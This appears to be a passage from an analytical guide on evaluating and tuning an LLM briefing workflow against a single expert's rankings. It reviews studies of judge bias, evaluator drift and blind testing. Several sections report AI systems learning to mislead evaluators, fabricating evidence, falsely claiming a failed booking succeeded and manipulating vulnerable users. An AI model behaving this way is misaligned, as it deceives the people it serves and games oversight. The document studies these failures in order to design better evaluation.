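An LLM judge that replaces the analyst has its own biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of people, four reward models and three LLM judges. A language model rewrote answers to produce pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair.

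People chose the longer answer 33.7% of the time and the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Both people and the reward models strongly favoured lists.

On sycophancy, LLM judges picked the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models favoured it no more than people did. With 100 pairs, the margin of error for a figure near 50% is about 10 points, so the gap between LLM judges and people is too large to be chance. This matters for small teams, which are much more likely to prompt an LLM judge than to train a reward model.

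The reward models' training data may explain some of their biases. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the people who labelled that data picked it 54.4% of the time. Jargon may accompany real expertise in ordinary answers, but the rewritten pairs added it without any extra expertise. People mostly rejected the jargon in those pairs, while the reward models still favoured it far more often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost, but this only reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

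Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters had no preference for agreeable answers, but the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments clearly preferred them. One likely reason is that the raters were reading replies to someone else's opinion, whereas the participants were reading about themselves, or imagining that they were. The analyst is more like the participants when a briefing concerns a forecast she has defended, and more like the raters when she has no stake in the subject.

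If an LLM judge prefers long drafts, the worked examples in its prompt might correct that, because the analyst often remarks on brevity. They're less likely to correct a preference for vague drafts if she has never had to reject one.

### When the system knows who is reading

A workflow needs information about the analyst's opinions before it can tailor drafts to them. Her colleague may supply it by pasting her remarks into the drafting prompt, or by adding a line such as "the reader is sceptical of the subsidy". *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such information without any retraining, by giving 13 language models the same questions with and without a user profile and excerpts from the user's past conversations.

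Across 3,000 test cases, the models brought up irrelevant personal details, offered a narrower range of options and agreed more with the user's position when they had this information. Scores on the three measures worsened by an average of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7% respectively. These percentages are changes in scores, some of them assigned by LLM judges, not the share of answers that showed each problem. The researchers chose past conversations close to the subject of each question to draw out personalisation, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary use.

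The measure of narrowing separates wanted from unwanted adaptation quite well. For each question, the researchers listed the options that would be useful to that particular user, then counted how many of them the model offered over 20 attempts. Leaving out options the user didn't need would not lower a model's score. In the briefings, it is helpful personalisation to leave out background the analyst already knows, but leaving out a policy option because her profile suggests she wouldn't like it makes the briefing worse even for her.

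This kind of movement can appear in the first draft after the colleague edits the prompt, without repeated rounds. But rankings that reward agreement would encourage him to keep the line in.

### Experiments that trained models for approval

Two experiments from 2024 tested the effects of training small models on feedback from people who miss things or want the wrong things. The first has since drawn serious criticism.

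Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They rewarded the first using a model of human judgement, trained either on ratings of similar arguments or on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the second when its programs passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked code with a few simple tests.

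People then judged outputs from before and after training. The 35 evaluators who judged answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes. They didn't know which version had produced an output, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Errors in all judgements, before → after |
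|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The story model's invented evidence became more convincing, and the programs became harder to read while passing more of the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often.

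*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found major problems in the earlier paper's code. The code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), from an average of about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the stories at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

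Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the learned score no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but still didn't fall as the score rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't fully explain the original decline. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions, even though they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

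Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the model and the judge can usually see the material, but they are more relevant to a workflow where neither can. If the LLM judge reads the analyst's drafts without the archive, it can't distinguish supported claims from invented ones, so it will reward whichever sound better supported.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied feedback from users instead of paid annotators in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts from simulated users. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot failed to book a ticket, but the user couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor feedback if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the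 booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. The workflow that stops mentioning failed archive searches would be a milder version of the same behaviour.

In a therapy setting, the researchers made only some users likely to reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when these were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change. Adding safety examples to training didn't make the chatbot much less harmful. Using LLM judges to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation.

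Language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. Their experiment shows what training can do with exploitable feedback, but it doesn't measure how common such feedback is. Chandna and colleagues, who include a lead researcher from the Williams experiment, accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how much it happens with feedback from annotators.

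### How much of this carries over to a spreadsheet

The analyst can apply written criteria and check facts like an annotator, but she is also a user who reads the briefings for her own work and may enjoy being right.

Careful ranking gives a better signal than a thumbs-up, and checking facts helps most directly, because it makes her more likely to notice an omission. At 15 minutes per draft, though, checking all 20 would take five hours a week. Blind ranking, where she doesn't know which version of the workflow wrote a draft, stops her from favouring the new version just because she expects it to be better, but a confident tone can still sway her. Wen and colleagues' evaluators didn't know which version they were judging either, and their judgements still got worse.

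Written reasons probably help, though the evidence is indirect. Most of Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters had to justify their choices, and they chose the longer answer only a third of the time, but the study had no comparison group that judged the same answers without giving reasons. Unlike a thumbs-up, a written reason also gives the colleague something to question. If the analyst writes "more decisive", he can ask whether the evidence supports the decisiveness before he turns her remark into an instruction.

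The spreadsheet loop also involves far fewer outputs. Williams and colleagues drew on 128,000 starting prompts across their settings, whereas twenty weeks of ranking cover 400 drafts. If a deceptive trick appears in one draft in 1,000, the analyst has only about a 33% chance of ever seeing it, so her rankings are unlikely to reinforce it. But half of the drafts may omit caveats from the start. Tuning her workflow is therefore much more likely to amplify ordinary weaknesses than to produce an elaborate deception.

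Hand-written prompt edits are another safeguard because people can read them, and the colleague is unlikely to write "hide failed searches". He might well write "be decisive", though, and the model could follow that instruction by stating uncertain forecasts as facts, so less optimisation pressure doesn't guarantee a small effect.

Training the model on winning drafts removes that safeguard and makes the loop more like the experiments. Williams and colleagues saw similar results in preliminary tests with a variant of expert iteration, a method that trains a model on its own best-scoring outputs. An automatic optimiser that scores thousands of drafts with an LLM judge would also find rarer tricks, and could keep raising the judge's score after the drafts had stopped improving. The analyst's care in ranking the original 20 drafts would then protect the briefings only as far as the judge had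 learned to apply the same standards.

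## Do the evaluator's own preferences change during the process?

An evaluator's standards usually change while she tunes a workflow. The clearest evidence is that people revise their criteria as they read outputs. There is weaker evidence that evaluators become more generous or stricter over time. As the workflow changes, it might also shift the evaluator's taste in the same direction. The evidence for this comes mostly from related experiments and mathematical models, but if it happens, the drift could go further than the earlier calculations suggest and be harder to notice.

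### Four explanations for a changed score

Suppose the analyst gives a style B draft 7 out of 10 in January and 5 in April, although nobody has edited it. To see what might have happened, write her score as

score = leniency + (weight on accuracy × accuracy) + (weight on brevity × brevity) + noise.

Her scores may differ because of noise. Perhaps she was tired in April, and next week she would give the draft a 7 again. Random inconsistency like this has no direction, so it isn't drift.

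Her leniency may have fallen. In that case she would now take about two points off every draft, whatever its style.

Her criteria may have changed. She might now give brevity more weight, or she might have added a criterion that wasn't in the January formula, such as whether the draft opens with the recommendation. Style B would then lose points while style A kept them.

The fourth explanation concerns what caused the change. The analyst might value brevity more because the committee complained about length, or because reading the workflow's short drafts for three months has made long ones feel slow. The workflow has changed her preferences only in the second case. It could also make her less lenient if she reads better drafts every week and comes to expect more.

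The right response depends on why the scores changed. Averaging repeated scores reduces random inconsistency, and a shift in leniency matters mainly when comparing scores from different months. When the analyst's criteria change, somebody has to decide whether the new ones are better. If the workflow caused the change, the analyst's growing satisfaction is poor evidence that the briefings have improved.

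### What a ranking hides

If the analyst becomes one point more generous to every draft, her average score rises by a point, but her ranking stays the same. The ranks of 20 drafts average 10.5 every week, however strict she is. A spreadsheet of weekly ranks therefore can't show whether she has become more lenient or whether the whole batch has improved.

This is partly an advantage, because a leniency shift between sessions can't distort tuning that relies on comparisons within each session. It can distort tuning on scores pooled across sessions. Suppose she gives all 20 drafts a 5 in January, when 10 of them are in style A and 10 in style B. In April she is more generous and gives all 20 a 6, but now 18 are in style A. She scored the two styles the same each month, yet over both months style A averages 5.64 and style B 5.17. A judge fitted to the pooled scores would wrongly learn that she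 prefers A.

A change in the analyst's criteria affects her rankings, but so does a change in the drafts, and she sees new ones each week. If short drafts rank higher in April than they did in January, she may value brevity more, or April's short drafts may be better. Ranking an old draft again can also mislead, because a fall from fourth place to twelfth may only mean that it is up against stronger drafts.

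### Why grading changes the criteria

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study in which nine people tried EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's outputs. An LLM suggests criteria, which the user can edit. The user then grades some outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen chooses the checks that best match those grades.

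The nine participants were software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and consultants, all with experience building products on language models. The researchers gave them a prompt that told GPT-3.5-Turbo to pick out up to three well-known people or things named in a tweet, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. The participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks for 100 outputs while thinking aloud.

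Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

The rule about hashtags also turned out to be unclear. Some outputs listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike". One participant wanted such names left out altogether, while another objected only to the # symbol. A third, who had not thought about the difference before grading, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

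Shankar and colleagues describe this as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Their examples suggest three reasons why grading changes the criteria. It reveals failures nobody had imagined, it presents borderline cases that a vague rule doesn't settle, and it shows people what the system can do, so they adjust their expectations to match. The first two make the criteria more complete. The third is riskier, because relaxing a criterion from "all" to "most" may correct an excessive demand, or it may lower the standard to whatever the model achieves.

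Grades can also stay the same after the evaluator changes her mind. One participant twice mentioned giving an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. If the analyst does the same, her spreadsheet will look stable after her opinion has changed, and the workflow will keep learning a rule she no longer believes in.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, since a new prompt or model produces new kinds of output. Their study couldn't test this because each participant had only one short session. Most participants also worked on a task someone else had chosen. People who have never extracted names from tweets have little reason to hold firm views about how to do it, so some of what looked like drift may have been participants learning an unfamiliar task. An analyst who has written briefings for ten years would probably start with firmer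 criteria.

### Learning, or overfitting to the drafts

Experts working in their own field change their criteria too. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people like those they serve. Each participant read a prompt, such as a request for advice on breakfast cereals, and wrote criteria for a good AI answer. They then read three answers from different language models and revised their criteria or added new ones.

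Before seeing any answers, the experts mostly wrote criteria based on professional knowledge. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to contain less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. After reading the answers, the experts paid more attention to presentation. The average number of criteria the dietitians wrote about whether an answer was understandable rose from zero in the first phase to 4.2 in the second.

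Some later criteria corrected errors. For example, one dietitian added a rule against recommending the paleo diet after an answer had recommended it. Other criteria described something an answer already did. After one answer began by telling the user that the cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added the criterion that answers should say so right away. In this second phase, the criteria of experts, lay users and LLMs became more alike, often because all three groups had drawn on features of the same answers.

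Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether criteria drift is partly overfitting to the outputs people saw. They don't settle the question, though they could have by showing different outputs to different groups and comparing the resulting criteria. They also didn't test whether the revised criteria led to better judgements.

The same doubt applies if the analyst writes the criterion "opens with the recommendation" after a month of drafts that do so. She may have discovered something that makes briefings more useful, or she may be describing what she is used to. The second becomes more likely if she can't explain how the criterion helps the reader, or if it stops making sense when she applies it to good briefings from elsewhere.

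Advice on what to do about this differs. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs, then return later to look for errors and omissions. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) instead describes Attune, a scoring tool that derives criteria from the outputs by comparing what those with the same score have in common and what distinguishes them from those with other scores. This can uncover standards that an expert would never have thought to write down, but it won't reveal a fault that all the outputs share. For the briefings, it seems best for the analyst to write her own criteria first and then add any she finds by comparing outputs. Her first list would record what she wanted before the workflow could influence her, and it would show which criteria she added later.

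### Researchers who rated the same idea twice

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) is the closest direct test of how changing standards affect tuning. The researchers collected people's ratings, tuned a system on them, and then had people from the same group rate its new selections.

The participants were 63 researchers at Duke University, 21 of them faculty. Each participant rated seven research ideas in each of two waves, typically about three weeks apart. GPT-4o had generated six of the seven. The other was a human-written control, taken from a published paper close to the participant's field. Participants saw the same control in both waves but weren't told that an idea would return. It served as an anchor item, an unchanged output that evaluators judge again in a later round to reveal evaluator drift. Participants rated every idea on eight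 qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

An LLM evaluator selected the AI ideas from a pool of 100 for each participant. In the first wave, it combined its ratings of the eight qualities using weights the researchers had chosen. The researchers then fitted it to the human ratings from that wave by adjusting its rating of each quality to match people's ratings and re-estimating the weights. The fitted evaluator selected six ideas from the same pool for the second wave. On ideas held back from the fitting, its prediction error was 1.86, compared with 15.35 when all the qualities had equal weight.

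Individual ratings of the control idea were fairly unstable. Their test-retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement between the two waves. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a change in one person's score would have to be about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise. The reliability figure may also overstate how consistently a person would rank several ideas, because someone who rates everything generously will tend to give a single idea a high score both times.

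On average, the control idea's overall score rose by 0.44 points between the waves. The AI ideas chosen after tuning scored 0.29 points higher than those chosen before it. To correct for changing standards, the researchers subtracted each person's change on the control from their change on the AI ideas. The average corrected change was −0.16 points, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They conclude that the gains from tuning to one snapshot of people's judgements did not persist after accounting for drift.

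### How much the correction can support

The logic of the correction is sound, because if people score an unchanged idea higher than before, higher scores for new ideas don't prove that the new ideas are better. But the data support a weaker conclusion than Zhang and colleagues draw.

The researchers didn't clearly establish that people had become more lenient. The 95% interval for the control's rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01, which includes zero. When they repeated the analysis with different rules for removing outliers, the rise stayed between 0.31 and 0.48 points, but its statistical significance depended on the rule.

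The correction also adds a lot of noise. The reported effect sizes imply that changes in the control score had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points across participants, compared with about 2.4 for the corrected changes. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the single control idea that each person rated. The interval for the corrected change includes 0.29, so the tuned selections may have kept all of their apparent gain, but it also includes losses of more than half a point. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the improvement lasted or vanished.

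In the study, the fitted evaluator chose all the AI ideas in the second wave. A group that rated untuned selections in that wave would have given a more direct answer. The same amount of time would have passed for both groups, so the difference between them would have estimated the effect of tuning without relying on the control. Zhang and colleagues suggest a future experiment with tuned, untuned and deliberately mistuned selections.

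The two sets of AI ideas were also quite similar. On average, 2.78 of a participant's six ideas appeared in both waves. Among ideas that appeared in only one wave, the uncorrected gain was 0.57 points and the corrected gain was 0.12, which was still far from significant.

In another small experiment, a separate group of 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas twice, and their scores rose by only 0.13 points (95% interval −0.24 to 0.51). Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that familiarity with the survey did not cause the control's rise. But if people become more lenient over a few weeks, this group should have done so too. Subtracting 0.13 points for leniency instead of 0.44 would leave the tuned selections with a gain of 0.16 points. This comparison is rough because the groups differed, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the estimate of leniency.

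The study also differs from the analyst's loop because the researchers fitted the evaluator to pooled ratings from 41 faculty members, while two thirds of the final participants weren't faculty. So the experiment can't show how long an improvement lasts when a system is tuned to the same person who judges it.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each of the eight qualities contributed to overall scores and found no significant change between the waves. This may be the study's most useful result for the analyst. If the weights on her criteria stay roughly constant while her leniency shifts, comparisons made in January can still be a good guide in April, even though scores from January can't.

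This doesn't contradict the EvalGen study. The survey fixed and defined the eight qualities in advance, so participants couldn't add a ninth after noticing a new kind of flaw. They also had only three weeks and 14 ratings of each quality to change their preferences. The analyst fills in a blank remarks column for months, which leaves much more room for criteria drift.

### People who absorb an AI's bias

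None of the evidence so far isolates the effect of an AI system on a person's judgement. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) does, using a simple task with a correct answer. People saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

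An initial group of 50 people showed a slight bias, answering "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on those answers, and it labelled 65% of new sets as more sad. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it showed almost no bias.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the pattern in people's answers is hard to learn, a system can improve its predictions by giving the more common answer more often. In the extreme case, the researchers trained the classifier on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and it gave that answer every time. When the labels were accurate but had the same small bias, the classifier's bias stayed at 3%. Similarly, if the analyst slightly favours style A and her choices are otherwise hard to predict, a judge trained on her rankings may favour style A much more consistently than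 she does.

Another 50 people then worked with the biased classifier. In each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer, and could change theirs. Before working with the classifier, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During the experiment, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the classifier's answer to the same set, so they had started to judge new faces as it did, rather than only deferring to it case by case.

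When the answers came from other people instead, participants' bias did not grow. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference partly to the classifier's larger and more consistent bias and partly to how people regard AI. Participants who saw the classifier's answers but believed they came from a person also became more biased, but less so. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

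The closest equivalent in the briefing workflow would be an LLM judge whose grades appear in the spreadsheet before the analyst enters her own. If those grades exaggerate her liking for style A, her own preference may gradually shift to match them. Such influence can also be useful. At Honeycomb, reading an LLM judge's critiques helped the expert notice his own inconsistency, and Glickman and Sharot found that people's judgements improved when they worked with an accurate AI.

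The experiment is less informative about an analyst who only reads drafts. Its participants saw explicit verdicts, and they judged faces for a fraction of a second instead of evaluating a page of text. The people who became more biased also hadn't trained the classifier themselves. The results show how each half of a feedback loop can work, but nobody in the experiment went through the whole loop repeatedly.

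### When taste and workflow move together

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* models the whole loop mathematically. As in the earlier selection model, a person picks favourites from a system's outputs and the system learns to imitate those favourites. In this model, the person's preferences also move toward what the system now produces.

The model represents each output by a list of features and the person's taste by a list of weights on those features. The more closely an output's features match the weights, the more likely the person is to pick it. After each round of retraining, the weights change to

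new weights = (1 − β) × old weights + β × average features of the new outputs,

where β determines how quickly the person adapts. If β is 0.1, taste moves a tenth of the way toward the current outputs in each round.

Without reference data, every output has a possible final state in which the system produces only that output and the person's taste matches it. The paper proves that an output will take over if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the system and the person's preferences, a result called "winner lock-in". When preferences stay fixed, the loop ends with whatever the person likes best among the outputs the system could produce at the start, but when preferences change, the result also depends on what the system happened to produce early on.

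A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how this might work for the briefings. The share of style A follows the same pairwise selection rule as before. After each round, the analyst's probability of choosing A over B moves a tenth of the way toward A's current share.

| Starting share of A | Starting preference for A | Reference data | Share of A after 10 rounds | Preference after 10 rounds |
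|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60%, fixed | None | 89% | 60% |
| 50% | 60%, changing | None | 95% | 73% |
| 70% | 50%, changing | None | 95% | 72% |
| 30% | 50%, changing | None | 5% | 28% |
| 50% | 60%, changing | Half, split evenly between A and B | 53% | 56% |

In the second row, the changing preference makes almost no difference at first. After five rounds, style A's share is about 74% whether her preference changes or not. Her preference weakens slightly in the first round, because A's share, 55%, is still below her preference of 60%. The two cases differ noticeably only later, as she gets used to a workflow that writes mostly in style A. A short trial could therefore miss the effect.

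The third and fourth rows show lock-in. The analyst starts with no preference, but the workflow already favours one style. She gradually comes to prefer that style, and her choices then make it more common. Her taste comes from the original prompt, but by the tenth round it would look like a clear and stable preference that the workflow had learned from her. She would be pleased with the briefings in either case, so asking whether she likes them would not reveal which style would have served her better.

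Reference data split evenly between the styles changes the outcome in the last row. If it makes up more than a third of each round's examples, the toy model's only stable outcome is equal shares of A and B, with no preference between them. Below a third, lock-in remains possible. If reference data makes up a tenth of the examples, style A's share would eventually settle near either 94% or 6%. If the preference had stayed fixed at 60%, the same tenth would have held A's share near 79%, as calculated earlier.

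Reference data prevents lock-in, but in this model it also erases the analyst's original preference, because her taste adapts to what she reads and over time the reference set determines what she reads. If she preferred A because she had thought carefully about what readers need, losing that preference would be a drawback. Whoever chooses the reference data would shape her taste as well as the briefings.

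With enough reference data, the full model provably has a single stable outcome, which the loop reaches from any starting point. For the proof to hold, its formula implies that reference data must make up more than five sixths of each round's training examples, even when preferences barely affect choices. For a person who would pick a perfectly matching output over its opposite 88% of the time, the share must be over 99.7%. These are worst-case limits, and less reference data may be enough in practice.

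In another experiment, the loop ran for 20 rounds on the CIFAR-10 pictures. When a simulated user started out preferring aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes in the generated pictures rose from about 10% to over 95%. When the user started out preferring cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of each round's training data was real pictures, all ten classes kept nearly equal shares in both cases.

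These runs show that the outcome can depend on where the loop starts, but they don't isolate the effect of changing preferences. The simulated user began with a strong preference for one class, and that preference moved only 1% of the way toward the current outputs each round, so a user with fixed preferences would probably have produced much the same takeover.

The model's largest assumption is that people come to like what they see more of. Glickman and Sharot's results make that plausible for judgements under uncertainty, but people also get bored. If the analyst grew tired of briefings that all opened the same way, her preference would move away from the common style, which would slow or reverse its spread. Neither the theory nor the simulated users can show which effect is stronger for a real person who reads 20 briefings a week.

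### Methods that follow a changing evaluator

If preferences change, a system that treats all past rankings equally will fit an average of the person's old and new views. Two simple alternatives are a sliding window, which uses only recent comparisons, such as those from the past five weeks, and discounting, which keeps all comparisons but gives older ones less weight. If each week's rankings count for 10% less than the following week's, the total weight never exceeds ten weeks' worth, however long the analyst continues.

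*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) develops a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) for changing preferences. In one experiment, simulated preferences changed over 100 time steps, with 20 comparisons at each step. The new method did better than ordinary DPO, which assumes preferences stay fixed. The authors also compared it with a sliding-window version and tested it on Meta's language model Llama 2.

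These methods involve a trade-off between keeping the rankings current and having enough of them. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling the data from every round, but their simulated evaluator never changed. A real evaluator's older rankings may reflect views she no longer holds. However, the analyst produces only 20 ranked drafts a week, so a short window would leave the judge with very little evidence and could make it fit random inconsistencies in her rankings.

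Such methods can detect at most that her choices have changed, not whether the workflow should adapt to the change. If she ranks short drafts higher in April because the committee asked for shorter briefings, it is sensible to give January's rankings less weight. But if the cause is that she has been reading short drafts for three months, the same adjustment discounts the only rankings she made before the workflow had influenced her.

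## How can drift be told apart from improvement?

The most reliable way to tell drift from improvement is to compare the tuned workflow with the original on the same subjects and the same day, and to include a judge who had no part in the tuning. Higher scores from the analyst aren't enough to show improvement. Suppose her average score for a week's drafts rises from 6.0 in January to 6.8 in April. The drafts may be better, they may suit her taste better, or she may have become more generous, as the researchers who rated the same idea twice perhaps did. Her average would rise by the same 0.8 points even if the drafts lost 0.3 points of quality, as long as they gained 0.6 in fit to her taste and she became 0.5 points more generous.

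### A blind test of the old workflow against the new

The test requires a copy of the original workflow, saved before tuning begins, including its prompts, examples, selection rule and model version. Saving January's drafts isn't enough, because the original and tuned workflows both have to write about new subjects. If the provider has retired the January model, the colleague can run the January prompts on the current one. The test then measures the effect of the prompt changes, but not of the change of model.

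In April, the colleague picks 20 subjects that were not used in the tuning and has each version write a briefing on each subject, using the same archive. He removes anything that identifies the version, shuffles the pairs and randomises which draft comes first. The analyst then ranks the two drafts in each pair. Her leniency that day and the subject's importance affect both drafts equally.

She may still recognise the new version by its style. The colleague can check by asking her to guess which draft in each pair is the new version. If she guesses right in 16 of 20 pairs, the test wasn't really blind, and her expectations may have influenced her choices.

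He also mixes in 20 pairs from January as anchor items, each with a style A and a style B draft. Pairs work better than single drafts because her verdict on a pair doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. She will reverse some verdicts through ordinary inconsistency, so the direction of the reversals matters more than their number. If the colleague picked the pairs at random and her standards haven't changed, she should reverse from A to B about as often as from B to A. Three reversals each way would suggest noise, while six that all favour A would suggest that her criteria have changed, because noise alone would produce six in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

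A held-out evaluator then ranks the same set. This is a competent person whose judgements are used only for testing, like OpenAI's separate labelers for InstructGPT. The colleague isn't suitable because he wrote the prompt edits. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that judges should represent the people who will use the output. By that standard, a committee member is a better choice than another analyst.

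The committee member shouldn't use a rubric based on the analyst's rankings, since that would only test whether the briefings follow that rubric. Kraus and Kroll retell a cautionary story about researchers who defined television violence in detail so that their raters would agree. The raters did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

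The test also needs an outcome that neither judge controls. Somebody who doesn't know which version produced a draft can check its figures against the sources and count missing caveats from a list written beforehand. Kraus and Kroll distinguish tasks with one observable answer, where disagreement means somebody made a mistake, from tasks that draw on personal beliefs and experience, where disagreement is informative. Counting wrong figures is the first kind of task, and judging whether a briefing is useful is closer to the second. The test could also measure readers' responses by giving half of the committee a draft from one version and half a draft from the other, then asking what they would decide and how much data supports the main estimate.

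Finally, the colleague records measures of length, format and variety, such as the word count, the share of drafts that open with the recommendation and the number of different policy options. These numbers don't measure whether the briefings are better, but they can help explain why one version wins. If the new drafts win mostly in pairs where they are much shorter, they are probably winning because of their length.

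More than one row of this table can apply at once:

| Result | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's verdicts on the anchor pairs move in one direction | Her criteria have changed. Her January and April scores aren't comparable, though her choices between old and new still reflect what she prefers now. | Whether the committee's needs changed too |
| The new version wins with her but not with the committee member | The workflow has adapted to her taste. If the briefings are for the committee, this is system drift. | The pairs on which the two disagree |
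| It wins with both, but outcomes don't improve | Both may like the same style or be swayed by the same confident tone. The new drafts may also just be pleasanter to read. | Whether it still wins when the drafts are of similar length |
| It wins with both, and outcomes improve | The workflow has improved, at least on subjects like those in the test. | Unusual or difficult subjects |
| Variety falls | The workflow has narrowed. A uniform layout may be welcome, but fewer policy options probably aren't. | Which options each version offers on the same subject |

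### How much data this takes

If the new version wins 12 of 20 pairs, the 95% interval for its true win rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so the analyst may strongly prefer the new version or mildly prefer the old one.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate p at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs roughly

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

comparisons. This gives:

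| True win rate of the new version | Comparisons needed | Weeks at 20 pairs a week |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 39 |
| 60% | 194 | 10 |
| 70% | 47 | 2 to 3 |
| 80% | 20 | 1 |

Judging 194 pairs at three minutes per draft would take each judge more than 19 hours. Yet in the selection model, a 60% preference was enough to make the briefings almost all style A after ten rounds. Tuning can therefore amplify a preference too weak for a test of ordinary size to detect.

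Showing that the two judges disagree is harder still, because only the pairs on which they choose differently can show a difference between them. Suppose the new version wins 14 of 20 pairs with the analyst and 10 with the committee member, which looks like the second row of the table. If they disagree on eight pairs, and the analyst prefers the new draft in six of those, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. "Not with the committee member" may just mean that there were too few pairs.

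Detecting rare errors also takes a large sample. If a checker finds no serious errors in 20 drafts, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%.

### What a one-person team can learn from 20 rows

Twenty pairs are enough to detect large differences. Winning 15 or more would be statistically significant, and a version with a true win rate of 80% would win that many about 80% of the time. A version with a true win rate of 60% would do so only about 13% of the time.

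Some changes in the drafts are easier to detect than a preference between them. If the average length falls from 600 words to 450, with a standard deviation of 100 in each version, 20 drafts from each version leave almost no doubt that the workflow has changed. A change in how often caveats appear can be almost as clear. Suppose both versions cover the same 20 subjects, and an important caveat appears in 16 of the old drafts but only 9 of the new ones. If the new version dropped it on eight subjects and added it on one, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. A small team may therefore learn more by counting something it cares about than by asking which draft is better.

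For a team with only one expert, Chrome for Developers suggests relabelling a random 10% of the data blind a week later. That is only two of the analyst's 20 rows, so she would do better to repeat at least half. This would show how inconsistent she is, but not whether her taste differs from other people's. The guide also suggests having a second expert check a small subset. Even five pairs would be useful if the committee member wrote down reasons, because a single remark such as "I couldn't tell how certain this was" can reveal a problem that a win rate would not.

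The guide's final test for an LLM judge uses 15 to 20 fresh samples, which is too few to prove that the judge hasn't overfitted, even though the guide says similar scores there would prove it. If the judge agrees with the expert on 18 of 20 samples, its true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

### When the same test rows are used again

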